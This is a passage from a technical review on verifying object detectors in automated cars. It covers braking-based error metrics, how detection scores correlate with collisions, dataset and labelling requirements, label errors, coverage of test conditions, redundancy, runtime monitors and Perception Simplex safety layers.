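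A score in physical units is easier to examine. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. For a false object at distance *R*, which the car is approaching with a speed difference of Δ*v*, the braking needed after a reaction time *t* is

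*a* = Δ*v*² / (2 × (*R* − Δ*v* × *t*))

With a speed difference of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a false object 30 metres ahead would make the car brake gently, at 1.9 metres per second squared. At 10 metres, the car would brake at 7.1 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking. Kaul and colleagues multiply the average braking by the duration of the error to get the speed the car would lose needlessly. For a missed object, they use the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss.

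They applied this to three systems, two using lidar and one using lidar and cameras. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. For cars in nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced more false objects than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but they caused less lost speed in total. CenterPoint's total was 39,955 metres per second, against 60,242 for AB3DMOT, whose false objects lasted longer. On a second dataset, the order of these two systems was reversed.

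The method ignores lanes, so it can treat an oncoming car on the other side of the road as a threat. In nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the ego vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using it to pick out errors that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it to certify a system.

### Does a better score mean safer driving?

The most direct way to find out is to let cars drive on the output of different detectors and count the crashes. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report such a comparison from their own earlier work. It used closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next. They compared the collision rate with four scores:

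| Score | Strength of correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.806 |
| Mean score for safe box placement | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC, the average of the two above it | 0.925 |

NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed. The score for safe box placement measures whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. A box that is too large or too close lowers this score only slightly, which fits Mori's view of which direction of error is dangerous.

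Detectors with higher mAP tended to have fewer collisions. In a simple linear model, mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates (0.699² = 0.49), and NDS-USC for about 86%. A developer relying on mAP could therefore still choose the more dangerous of two detectors. These correlations come from one group's simulation, and the same group designed NDS-USC. They also only help to rank detectors, and don't show how high an NDS-USC a car needs to be safe enough.

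In the 2026 study, Liao and colleagues scored nine 3D detectors on nuScenes, some using cameras, some lidar and one both. Detectors with higher mAP and NDS did not always have higher NDS-USC. The camera-only PGD and the camera-lidar BEVFusion did well on mAP and NDS but placed their boxes less safely.

They then changed the training. Ordinary IoU treats all parts of an object alike, so they gave each point of the true box a weight that grows as the point gets closer to the car:

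*w* = (distance to the centre of the object / distance to the point)^*α*

If a vehicle's centre is 10 metres away and *α* = 2, a point on its near end at 8 metres has a weight of 1.56 and a point on its far end at 12 metres has a weight of 0.69. Training with this formula penalises a detector more for failing to cover the near end, which is the part the automated car would hit.

After six more rounds of training, PGD scored 65.36 out of 100 on NDS-USC with the new formula and 64.19 with the old one. PETR, another camera-based detector, scored 64.79 and 64.10. These gains, averaged over three runs, are small, but they did not reduce ordinary accuracy. PGD's mAP, for example, was 47.62 with the new formula and 46.86 with the old one.

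The effect was largest in SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, which is a network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path. SparseDrive still detects objects as an intermediate step, so Liao and colleagues could add their formula to that part of its training. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate of the planned paths fell 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. The NDS, the ordinary detection score, also fell, from 52.43 to 51.46, so a developer who selected models by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions.

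The test counts collisions by comparing each planned path with recorded traffic, which can't react to the car, and the plan doesn't affect what the car encounters next. Such open-loop collision scores have a poor record of predicting how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods and found a correlation of only 0.45 between a collision score on recorded data and driving quality in closed-loop simulation, partly because nearly all the methods had collision scores close to the maximum. A score that combined safety with progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90.

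*iPad* (2025) even reports a negative correlation for saved versions of another end-to-end model, so versions with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse. Neither study tested SparseDrive on nuScenes, and the 30% reduction may well survive a closed-loop test. Until someone runs one, the reduction is good evidence that detection training can change a planned path, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes.

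### Targets that hold for only one planner

As critics of this approach rightly point out, a target derived from the driving task depends on the planner. The same detector can be useless with one planner and excellent with another. Suppose a detector running at 30 frames per second returns a false stop sign in 1% of frames, and its errors are independent between frames. A planner that brakes at the first detection will brake needlessly about every three seconds. A planner that waits for five detections in a row will do so about once in ten years of continuous driving, and waiting adds less than two metres to its stopping distance at 30 mph.

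For a carmaker, this is a normal engineering problem, like recalculating the brakes for a heavier model. The carmaker knows its own planner and can recalculate the detector's targets when the planner changes. It can often reuse the recorded detections and labels, which is much cheaper than collecting new data. The objection is more damaging to public benchmarks, which rank detectors without specifying a planner. It also applies to the correlation of 0.925, which might differ with another planner in the simulator.

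Mori's guarantees allow one set of targets to cover many planners. Any planner that reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as guaranteed can use these targets, much as a perception contract fixes what the rest of the car may assume. The targets have to be conservative enough for the least capable planner that meets the guarantees, which is partly why so few objects in nuScenes turned out to be irrelevant.

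Detector targets are hardest to derive for end-to-end models. In SparseDrive, detection and planning are trained together in one network, so a change to the detection training also changed the planned paths. Engineers cannot hold such a planner fixed while they calculate what its detector must achieve. They could still set targets for the complete model, such as missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but they could not work out from these what the detection part has to do.

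Even with a fixed planner and a well-chosen target, testers still have to count the detector's misses. For stop signs, they need labelled recordings with enough faded, tilted and half-hidden signs to reveal the one in 20 that the detector never finds.

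## Treating the dataset as the specification

Even if engineers cannot write down what a faded stop sign looks like, they can write requirements for the images used to train a detector to find one. Detectors tend to reproduce the gaps and mistakes in these images. Requirements on data are also easy to check. For example, a program can count whether a dataset has at least 500 night-time images of stop signs, and two reviewers will get the same answer. *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Hsu, 2023) even defines verification as checking whether the training dataset meets the safety requirements.

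### Five requirements for a set of traffic-sign images

The BSI use case by Hawkins groups data requirements under four properties. Relevance means that the images match the car's surroundings and hardware. Accuracy concerns the labels and bounding boxes, balance concerns the number of examples per class, and completeness concerns the range of conditions. The dataset in the use case has about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign. The images come from German roads, but the car will drive in the UK.

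| Property | Requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images sufficiently represent those from the car's own camera | Use a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Remove images of other signs |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the labellers and check a random sample |
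| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of examples | Merge rare wildlife signs into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Images represent each viable combination of six conditions | Add synthetic images, because heavy rain is too rare |

These requirements are specific enough for a reviewer to dispute, and some of the checks fall short of them. Removing German signs does not add the signs that exist only in the UK, so the German images alone cannot meet the balance requirement. Merging the wildlife signs evens out the counts, but the detector then no longer has to tell those signs apart, which is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

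The six conditions also leave out distance, although the detector must find stop signs up to 80 metres away. A dataset in which every sign is 20 metres away could meet four of the five requirements. A reviewer could reject it only for not being "sufficiently representative".

### Testing data like an airbag trigger

ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, defines a separate V-model for datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, explains its stages. Engineers derive requirements for the dataset from the detector's safety requirements and the ODD. They then design the dataset, deciding what to record and what to simulate, and collect and label the images. Finally, they verify and validate the dataset and keep it up to date while the cars are on the road.

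The document lists nine properties that a safe dataset needs: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Engineers also look for possible defects at each stage up to labelling. For example, applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the plan might reveal that it includes no pedestrians at night.

One of Abbaspour and colleagues' sample requirements is that no labelled pedestrian may be more than 70% hidden. They test it on either side of the limit, with a pedestrian who is 69.9% hidden (pass) and one who is 70.1% hidden (fail), much as an engineer tests an airbag trigger at 29 g and 31 g. The requirement has the sharp limit that a detector lacks, but that limit only determines which images are acceptable. A detector trained on a dataset that passes may still miss people who are 60% hidden, and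 it gets no labelled examples of people who are 80% hidden.

Another sample requirement is that the dataset contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that this number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they don't provide a calculation to justify it.

Independence between the training and test sets is harder to check by counting. If developers put one frame of a video in the training set and the next in the test set, they test the detector on an image nearly identical to one it was trained on. Recording both sets on the same streets causes a similar problem. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on map-building networks, whose scores fell significantly when researchers stopped using the same places for training and testing.

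### More combinations than images

A complete dataset is hard to achieve because there are so many combinations to cover. Hawkins's six conditions, such as fog and glare, have three or four levels each and combine in 1,728 ways. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 combinations. Even if each of the 52,000 images showed a different one, 22,304 combinations would have no image.

One image per cell would not be enough for testing anyway. To be 95% confident that the detector finds at least 95% of the signs in a cell, testers need 59 independent images without a single miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Covering all the cells would take about 4.4 million images. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann et al., Bosch, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about pedestrians, whose clothing, size, surroundings and weather produce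 too many combinations for any test set.

Hawkins reduces the number by requiring only "viable" combinations, but doesn't specify which are viable. Suppose engineers rule out glare in the dark, in the heaviest rain and in the thickest fog. That leaves 918 combinations, or 39,474 cells. The reduction is safe only if the excluded combinations never occur, but a low sun can shine in under a rain cloud, and oncoming headlights cause glare at night.

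A more drastic reduction comes from combinatorial testing, which ordinary software engineers already use. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the share of all possible combinations of *t* settings that appear in a test set. With pairwise coverage, *t* is 2. Take three conditions that are each either present or absent: rain, darkness and occlusion. They have eight combinations, but four images cover every pair of settings:

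- no rain, daylight, nothing hidden
- rain and darkness, nothing hidden
- rain and occlusion, in daylight
- darkness and occlusion, no rain

About 20 well-chosen combinations of Hawkins's six conditions cover all 183 pairs of settings. Repeating these combinations for each of 43 classes gives about 860 cells, and 52,000 images would provide about 60 per cell if developers could spread them evenly.

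Pairwise coverage assumes that no more than two conditions are needed to cause a failure. None of the four images above shows a half-hidden sign in the rain at night, so a detector that fails only on that combination would pass. Hawkins's verification team added images of obscured signs in fog and low light because experts considered that combination difficult. A pairwise set might have left it out because it involves three conditions.

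Developers can also generate the missing images. Hawkins's team uses simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose using requirements to decide which synthetic images to generate, since collecting real ones is slow, depends on luck and can be dangerous. *FogDrive* (2026) provides about 133,000 simulated frames, showing the same scenes in clear air and at three densities of fog. Training on its foggy images worked better than removing fog from images before detection.

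A synthetic image of rain fills a gap in the dataset only if the detector responds to artificial rain as it would to real rain, and showing this requires separate evidence from the road. Independence also matters, because if the same software draws the rain for both the training and test sets, a detector may pass the test by learning to cope with that software's rain.

Even a test set that covers every situation can give a misleading overall score. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test images must cover all situations and also reflect how often each one occurs.

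This is a fair criticism of a single average taken from a pairwise set, but engineers can keep the results for each condition separate and weight them afterwards if they know how common the conditions are. Hawkins makes a related distinction by asking for equal class sizes in the development data but not in the verification data.

### What pedestrian datasets leave out

Hsu compared eight public pedestrian datasets, published between 2010 and 2020, with a list of driving conditions. Three included rain, but none included snow, fog or smoke. Three included pedestrians at night, but none recorded whether the car's headlights were on low or high beam. This omission is serious because several cars in Hsu's track tests warned of pedestrians more reliably on high beam. Hsu relied on the published descriptions, so some datasets may contain a few snowy images that their creators did not mention.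 Carmakers also have private data, which has its own gaps.

Other datasets fill some of these gaps. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) describes the Canadian CADC as the first public dataset to focus on real driving in snow. ACDC covers rain, fog, snow and night, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), while the much larger BDD100K has few images of fog. *Pedestrian Detection in Low-Light Conditions* (2024) lists a dataset that covers fog and heavy rain and records the car's speed and braking, but its images are thermal. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (*Descriptor*, 2026) provide 4,000 pairs of colour and infrared images in varied weather and light.

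Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) provide the most systematic recent set of scenarios in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*. They drove four types of route in each of six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light) and one route in ordinary light, making 25 scenarios. They labelled 30 images by hand for each scenario. About 560 of the labelled objects are people, or some 22 per scenario, which is too few to establish high pedestrian recall in any of them. The scenarios also treat weather and light as separate conditions, so none covers fog at night, and they do not distinguish between headlight beams.

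Some missing information is easy to add later. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes a process for finding gaps and planning new recordings, suggests looking up past weather and road types in public databases, although these may be less accurate than the recordings. Somebody has to record the headlight setting during the drive, because these databases don't include it.

### Labelling rules are requirements too

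A network learns from what its labellers draw, so the instructions they follow help to define "pedestrian" even if no engineer has approved them as a requirement. Definitions of the class vary. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) counts people in wheelchairs as riders, whereas Salay and Czarnecki count them as pedestrians. KITTI has a separate class for people sitting down, but the guidelines in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) count them as pedestrians.

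The dataset also needs a rule for images of people, such as those on posters. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people, treats photographs, drawings and reflections of people as ambiguous, so detecting or missing one does not affect the score. That is reasonable for comparing trackers, but stopping for a poster is an error in an emergency braking system, and one that this score would not count.

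The rule for labelling partly hidden people can decide whether a detection counts as correct. Suppose a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian whose full box would be 40 pixels wide and 100 high. EuroCity's labellers estimate the full box. A rule to mark only the visible part would give a box of 40 by 50. The IoU of these two boxes is 2,000 / 4,000, or 0.5, and the usual convention requires more than 0.5 for a match. A detector that perfectly follows one rule would therefore get a miss and a false positive under the other.

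*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes writing each labelling rule as a requirement with a situation, an action, a constraint and a reason. For example, when a pedestrian is half hidden, the labeller draws the full estimated body, including the feet, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the point where the feet touch the ground. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), practitioners report that labellers often do not know the purpose of their work, and that instructions change or lose details on the way from carmaker to supplier.

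Better labelling rules cannot remove all disagreement. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses a common rule for telling pedestrians from riders, which counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. This settles the case of a cyclist waiting at a traffic light, unless a parked car hides the cyclist's feet. Another rule could cover hidden feet, but other unclear cases would remain.

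Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity from the answers to a simpler question, whether the object is a human being:

*α* = 1 − (1 − *u* / *n*) × |2*y* − 1|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *u* the number of people who could not tell, and *y* the share of "yes" among the remaining answers. *α* is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if the answers split evenly or nobody can tell. With six "yes", three "no" and two "can't tell", *α* is 1 − 9/11 × 1/3, or 0.73.

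Researchers trained one pedestrian detector with all the EuroCity labels and another without those whose ambiguity, *α*, was 0.65 or more. They used a model to estimate how people would have answered. Removing the ambiguous labels from training improved precision but slightly lowered recall, especially for partly hidden pedestrians. Removing ambiguous pedestrians from the test set improved every score for both detectors. A developer could therefore improve a test result by deleting the pedestrians who are hardest to see from the test set.

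### How wrong labels change a test result

Labels can also be wrong. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) checked the pedestrian labels in KITTI. They replaced the question "What is a pedestrian?" with two easier ones, whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing, and put each to at least 11 people. Multiplying the two shares of answers gives the probability that the object is a pedestrian. If 90% see a human and 80% see someone standing or walking, that probability is 0.72. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and automatic tools for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them.

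The group then relabelled images from four datasets, as Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) report in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. These are the errors in the two driving datasets, as a percentage of the original number of labels:

| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Badly placed | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
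| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% figure exaggerates how careless KITTI's labellers were, because it includes objects in regions they had deliberately marked as "don't care". But the stricter count leaves out pedestrians that a detector needs to find. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.75 metres tall appears less than 40 pixels high when more than about 44 metres away, and SMIRK's detector has to find pedestrians at 80 metres.

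Correcting KITTI's labels reversed the ranking of two detectors. RT-DETR-L, which was trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that the detectors trained on KITTI had become biased towards its original labels. Rankings were largely stable across all four datasets, however, and both detectors' scores rose on Cityscapes.

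Missing labels can also turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians, but the labellers overlooked the 100 who were hardest to see. The detector finds 850 of the 900 labelled people and 20 of the others. Its measured recall is 850 / 900, or 94.4%, which meets SMIRK's requirement of 93%, but its true recall is 870 / 1,000, or 87%. The measured figure is too high because labellers and detectors tend to have trouble with the same people. The test also counts the 20 unlabelled people the detector found as false positives.

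The same mistake also harms training. If the network gives an unlabelled pedestrian a score of 0.9, the loss function treats the person as background and assigns a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. Training then pushes the network towards missing similar people.

### Covered conditions and learned ones

Critics of data requirements object that a detector may not have learned a condition just because its dataset covers it. Gohari and colleagues provide evidence on how far this is true. They used SAM3, a large model too slow to run in a car, to label their remaining images, and trained the faster YOLOv8 on them. YOLOv8's average score in adverse conditions rose from 34.2 to 50.2, and its score for fog on highways rose from 16.8 to 45.5. Adding images of a condition clearly helped, but the fog score is still poor. Gohari and colleagues consider even SAM3's average of 56.1 insufficient for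 safety-critical driving.

The gains may also be smaller on other roads, because the training and test images came from the same drives. The automatic labels were probably worst where the detector was weakest. On unlit highways, SAM3 itself scored only 26.8.

Listing the conditions is harder. Hawkins's use case has six, whereas the CV-HAZOP checklist, presented in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, has over 1,000 entries for things that might disturb a computer-vision system. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Engineers can shorten the list by judging which conditions matter, but they cannot prove from the dataset that they judged correctly.

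The case for coverage does not depend on the list being complete. NIST argues that measuring input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough, since measures based on program structure do not apply to many learned components. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage to choose more demanding test sets for a program that reads handwritten digits. Gladisch and colleagues expect to extend their list as experience grows. Carmakers can do this continually by collecting and labelling the images their cars get wrong, then retraining the detector.

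This defence justifies data requirements as a way to find weaknesses. If a dataset contains no pedestrians in snow, engineers have good reason to expect poor detection there and can collect more images or keep the car off snowy roads. Treating the dataset as a full specification would require a complete list of conditions and a network that learns everything on it, and nobody has shown either. Engineers can add a missing condition once they notice it, but a car may already have encountered it on the road.

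## Making the vehicle safe without a fully verified detector

A detector's mistake hurts somebody only if nothing else in the car prevents the crash. Many safety engineers therefore accept an imperfect detector and add safeguards around it that they can verify. The simplest safeguard is a second component with an easier task.

### Obstacles instead of pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to check, before training a model, whether ordinary code could meet the safety requirement. Ordinary code can't meet the requirement "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" because nobody can fully define a pedestrian. It can meet "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" because lidar or radar and conventional signal processing can establish whether something is there. The second requirement is also stronger, since every pedestrian is an obstacle.

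Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give a mathematical reason why avoiding a collision does not require a class label. Let *O*₁ to *O*ₘ be the areas that *m* obstacles occupy, and *x* the position of the car. Staying out of each area is the same as staying out of all of them combined:

*x* ∉ *O*₁ and *x* ∉ *O*₂ and … and *x* ∉ *O*ₘ ⇔ *x* ∉ *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ

The car needs only the distance to each obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that it must not cross. The right-hand side contains no object classes and does not separate one obstacle from the next. The car can also ignore a hidden object as long as it avoids whatever hides that object.

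This works well for parked vehicles but badly for pedestrians, because the car has to avoid the places that obstacles will occupy in a few seconds. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a planner needs to know which objects are pedestrians because their paths are hard to predict. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 13 metres to stop. If a child steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead, the car hits the child at 6.8 metres per second even if it starts braking immediately. A planner that recognises a child at the kerb can slow down beforehand, but one that only receives "obstacle beside the lane" must either keep its speed or slow down for every such obstacle, including litter bins.

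As a compromise, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car should treat the object as a pedestrian unless it is more than 8 feet tall. This rule needs no training, but it does not help when the detector confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a bin. They also mention the rarer case in which the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

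### How far a guarantee about obstacles reaches

Bansal and colleagues analysed an existing lidar program called Depth Clustering. The lidar sends out beams one above another at fixed angles, and the program calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a van it is 90 degrees. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

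Because this is plain geometry, they could derive a condition under which the program always finds an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*:

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. The condition provides a dividing line like that of an airbag trigger, which a pedestrian detector lacks. It holds only if the beams return from the object, which rules out smoke, fog and some transparent or very reflective surfaces. The lidar must also detect some road in front of the object, and the object must be at least about 18 centimetres wide at a distance of 75 metres.

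From the distance *D* at which detection is certain, less a small margin, engineers can calculate the highest safe speed *v*. With braking *a*ᵥ and a computing delay *L*, the car must satisfy

*v*² / (2*a*ᵥ) + *vL* ≤ *D*

Bansal and colleagues obtained a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h, for an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds. That limit corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Their rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the same car would have to stay below about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range of one metre would be shorter than the 3.9 metres at which the lowest beam reaches the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.

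The researchers tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public set of recordings from the robotaxi company. The labels included 7,565 obstacles that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the program's output. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in the other ten the program had split a vehicle into two. This is a strong result for clear weather, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same objects in successive frames.

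The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away from the car, so it would not cover the child at the kerb. It also covers only missed obstacles, because the proof leaves out the steps that filter out false alarms.

### Two channels that fail together

Redundancy could make object detection highly reliable even if no single detector has been proven to be. Suppose two detection channels each miss one object in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If their errors are independent, both miss one object in a million.

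Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the figure for errors that are not independent. If each channel fails with a small probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, then

probability that both fail ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

For rare errors, *ρ* is roughly the share of one channel's misses that the other channel repeats. With *p* = 0.001, even a small correlation removes most of the benefit:

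| Correlation *ρ* | Both channels miss the object |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 time in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 time in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 time in 1,660 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of image classifiers on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10's small photographs. For two networks trained on the same images, it was between 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference. Training the two networks on different images lowered the correlation only to between 0.57 and 0.66. On the letters, each network trained this way was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 1% of letters, but the measured correlation implies about 6.5%.

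The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were most certain. Among eight groups of images sorted by the networks' combined uncertainty, the correlation was 0.99 or higher in the most certain group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain. Some of the confident shared errors may come from wrong labels. Such errors are still a problem for a car, because neither a low confidence score nor a disagreement between the networks would reveal them.

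The researchers also trained networks to make different mistakes. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make the errors independent.

Engineers also need a large amount of test data to prove that two channels are independent. To show with 95% confidence that a channel misses fewer than one object in 1,000, they need about 3,700 labelled examples per channel, all of them detected. Showing directly that the pair misses fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million examples. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is low enough to skip this direct test takes about 2.7 million. Redundancy therefore saves almost no testing unless engineers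 have some other reason to believe the channels are independent.

Different types of sensors can fail independently, because mud on a camera lens, for example, does not affect a radar. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) therefore argues for separate sensing subsystems instead of the usual single channel that merges data from all the sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues also note that if a network merges its sensors' data at the start, engineers can test it only as a whole.

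Sensors that work differently can still share causes of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object, which both radar and lidar software may fail to separate from the background. It concludes that using different sensor principles can minimise shared causes but not eliminate them. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, add calibration and software faults that arise before the car combines its sensors' data. They also released a toolkit that inserts 94 kinds of fault into recorded camera, lidar and radar data, which engineers could use to look for faults that disable two channels at once.

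Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their figures do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The correlation between real camera and lidar channels could be much lower than 0.6, but a carmaker that multiplies their miss rates is assuming the correlation is almost zero.

A second channel also adds false alarms, and if either channel can trigger the brakes, the car brakes needlessly for the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree makes needless braking rarer, but the car then fails to brake whenever either channel misses. If each channel independently misses one time in 1,000, the car fails to brake about two times in 1,000.

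### What a camera-only car gives up

A car with several cameras and no lidar or radar can still have two channels, for example two networks or two overlapping views. But both channels depend on visible light, so darkness, glare and fog can affect them at the same time. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to bad weather, so it complements a camera well.

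A camera-only car also loses direct distance measurement and has to estimate distance from the geometry of the image. Bansal and colleagues chose lidar for their obstacle detector because its distance error grows in proportion to distance, whereas the error of a stereo camera, which compares images from two lenses, grows with the square of the distance. If both were off by 0.2 metres at 20 metres, the lidar would be off by 0.8 metres at 80 metres and the stereo camera by 3.2 metres.

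Camera-only designs are cheap and light, capture enough detail to tell a pedestrian from a post, and avoid the risk of a misaligned lidar. Conventional programs that don't use machine learning can also find obstacles with stereo cameras. But engineers would have to derive a new guarantee for such a program, and it would still be prone to errors in poor light because it relies on cameras.

### Comparing two detectors while the car drives

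A runtime monitor checks a detector's inputs or outputs while the car is moving and triggers a fallback if something looks wrong. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, for example, removed most false detections but caused more misses, which is the usual trade-off.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares a camera detector with a lidar detector. It works in three steps:

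- It calculates a safety zone from the car's speed, steering angle and braking ability, and ignores objects outside it.
- It discards detections that are too old, since the two sensors run at different rates, and reports an inconsistency if a discarded detection never had a match.
- It compares the class, distance, width and height of the remaining objects. If any object in one list has no sufficiently similar partner in the other, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

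The researchers tested the monitor in three scenes on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. When only the lidar channel detected a wooden dummy outside the safety zone, the monitor correctly reported no problem. When only the lidar channel detected the dummy inside the zone, it reported an inconsistency. When both channels detected a traffic light in the zone, it reported that they agreed.

These scenes confirm that the program does what its designers intended, but they don't show how often it misses faults or raises false alarms. The camera and lidar channels were also less different than their names suggest, because both used the same type of YOLO network and the distances came from the lidar camera.

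Like other partial specifications that compare two outputs, the monitor cannot determine which is correct. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, both lists are empty and the monitor reports that they agree.

False alarms could be frequent. Suppose each detector independently misses a visible object in 1% of comparisons, and the monitor makes ten comparisons a second. With one object in the safety zone, the lists would differ about every five seconds. The monitor could wait for several disagreements in a row, but a car at 14 metres per second travels 7 metres in each half-second of waiting.

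The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Aslam and colleagues note that an immediate stop may not be an option at high speed on a motorway, and that a driverless car has no one to take over. Their design therefore calls for the car to keep driving with reduced functions, but they left the details to future work.

### A learned layer beside a verifiable one

The Simplex design resolves some disagreements by making one side simple enough to verify. In control engineering, where the design originated, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine and a simpler, proven one takes over when necessary. Bansal and colleagues' Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car while Depth Clustering, the simpler detector, also checks for obstacles. If Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that the learned system has missed and the car might hit, the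 car brakes.

In simulation, the researchers deleted an obstacle from the learned system's output and varied the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. Below the limit of 17.71 metres per second, the outcomes matched those of an ideal car that braked from the first moment, but at higher speeds the car collided more often than the ideal one.

The safety layer corrects only for obstacles that the learned system fails to detect. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes until the learned system detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. It does this because hitting the deer may be better than causing a worse crash, and the safety layer cannot compare the two. This design does not protect a pedestrian whom the learned system detects but wrongly expects to stay on the pavement.

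Perception Simplex can also stop the car for objects that are not in its way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to reduce these stops.

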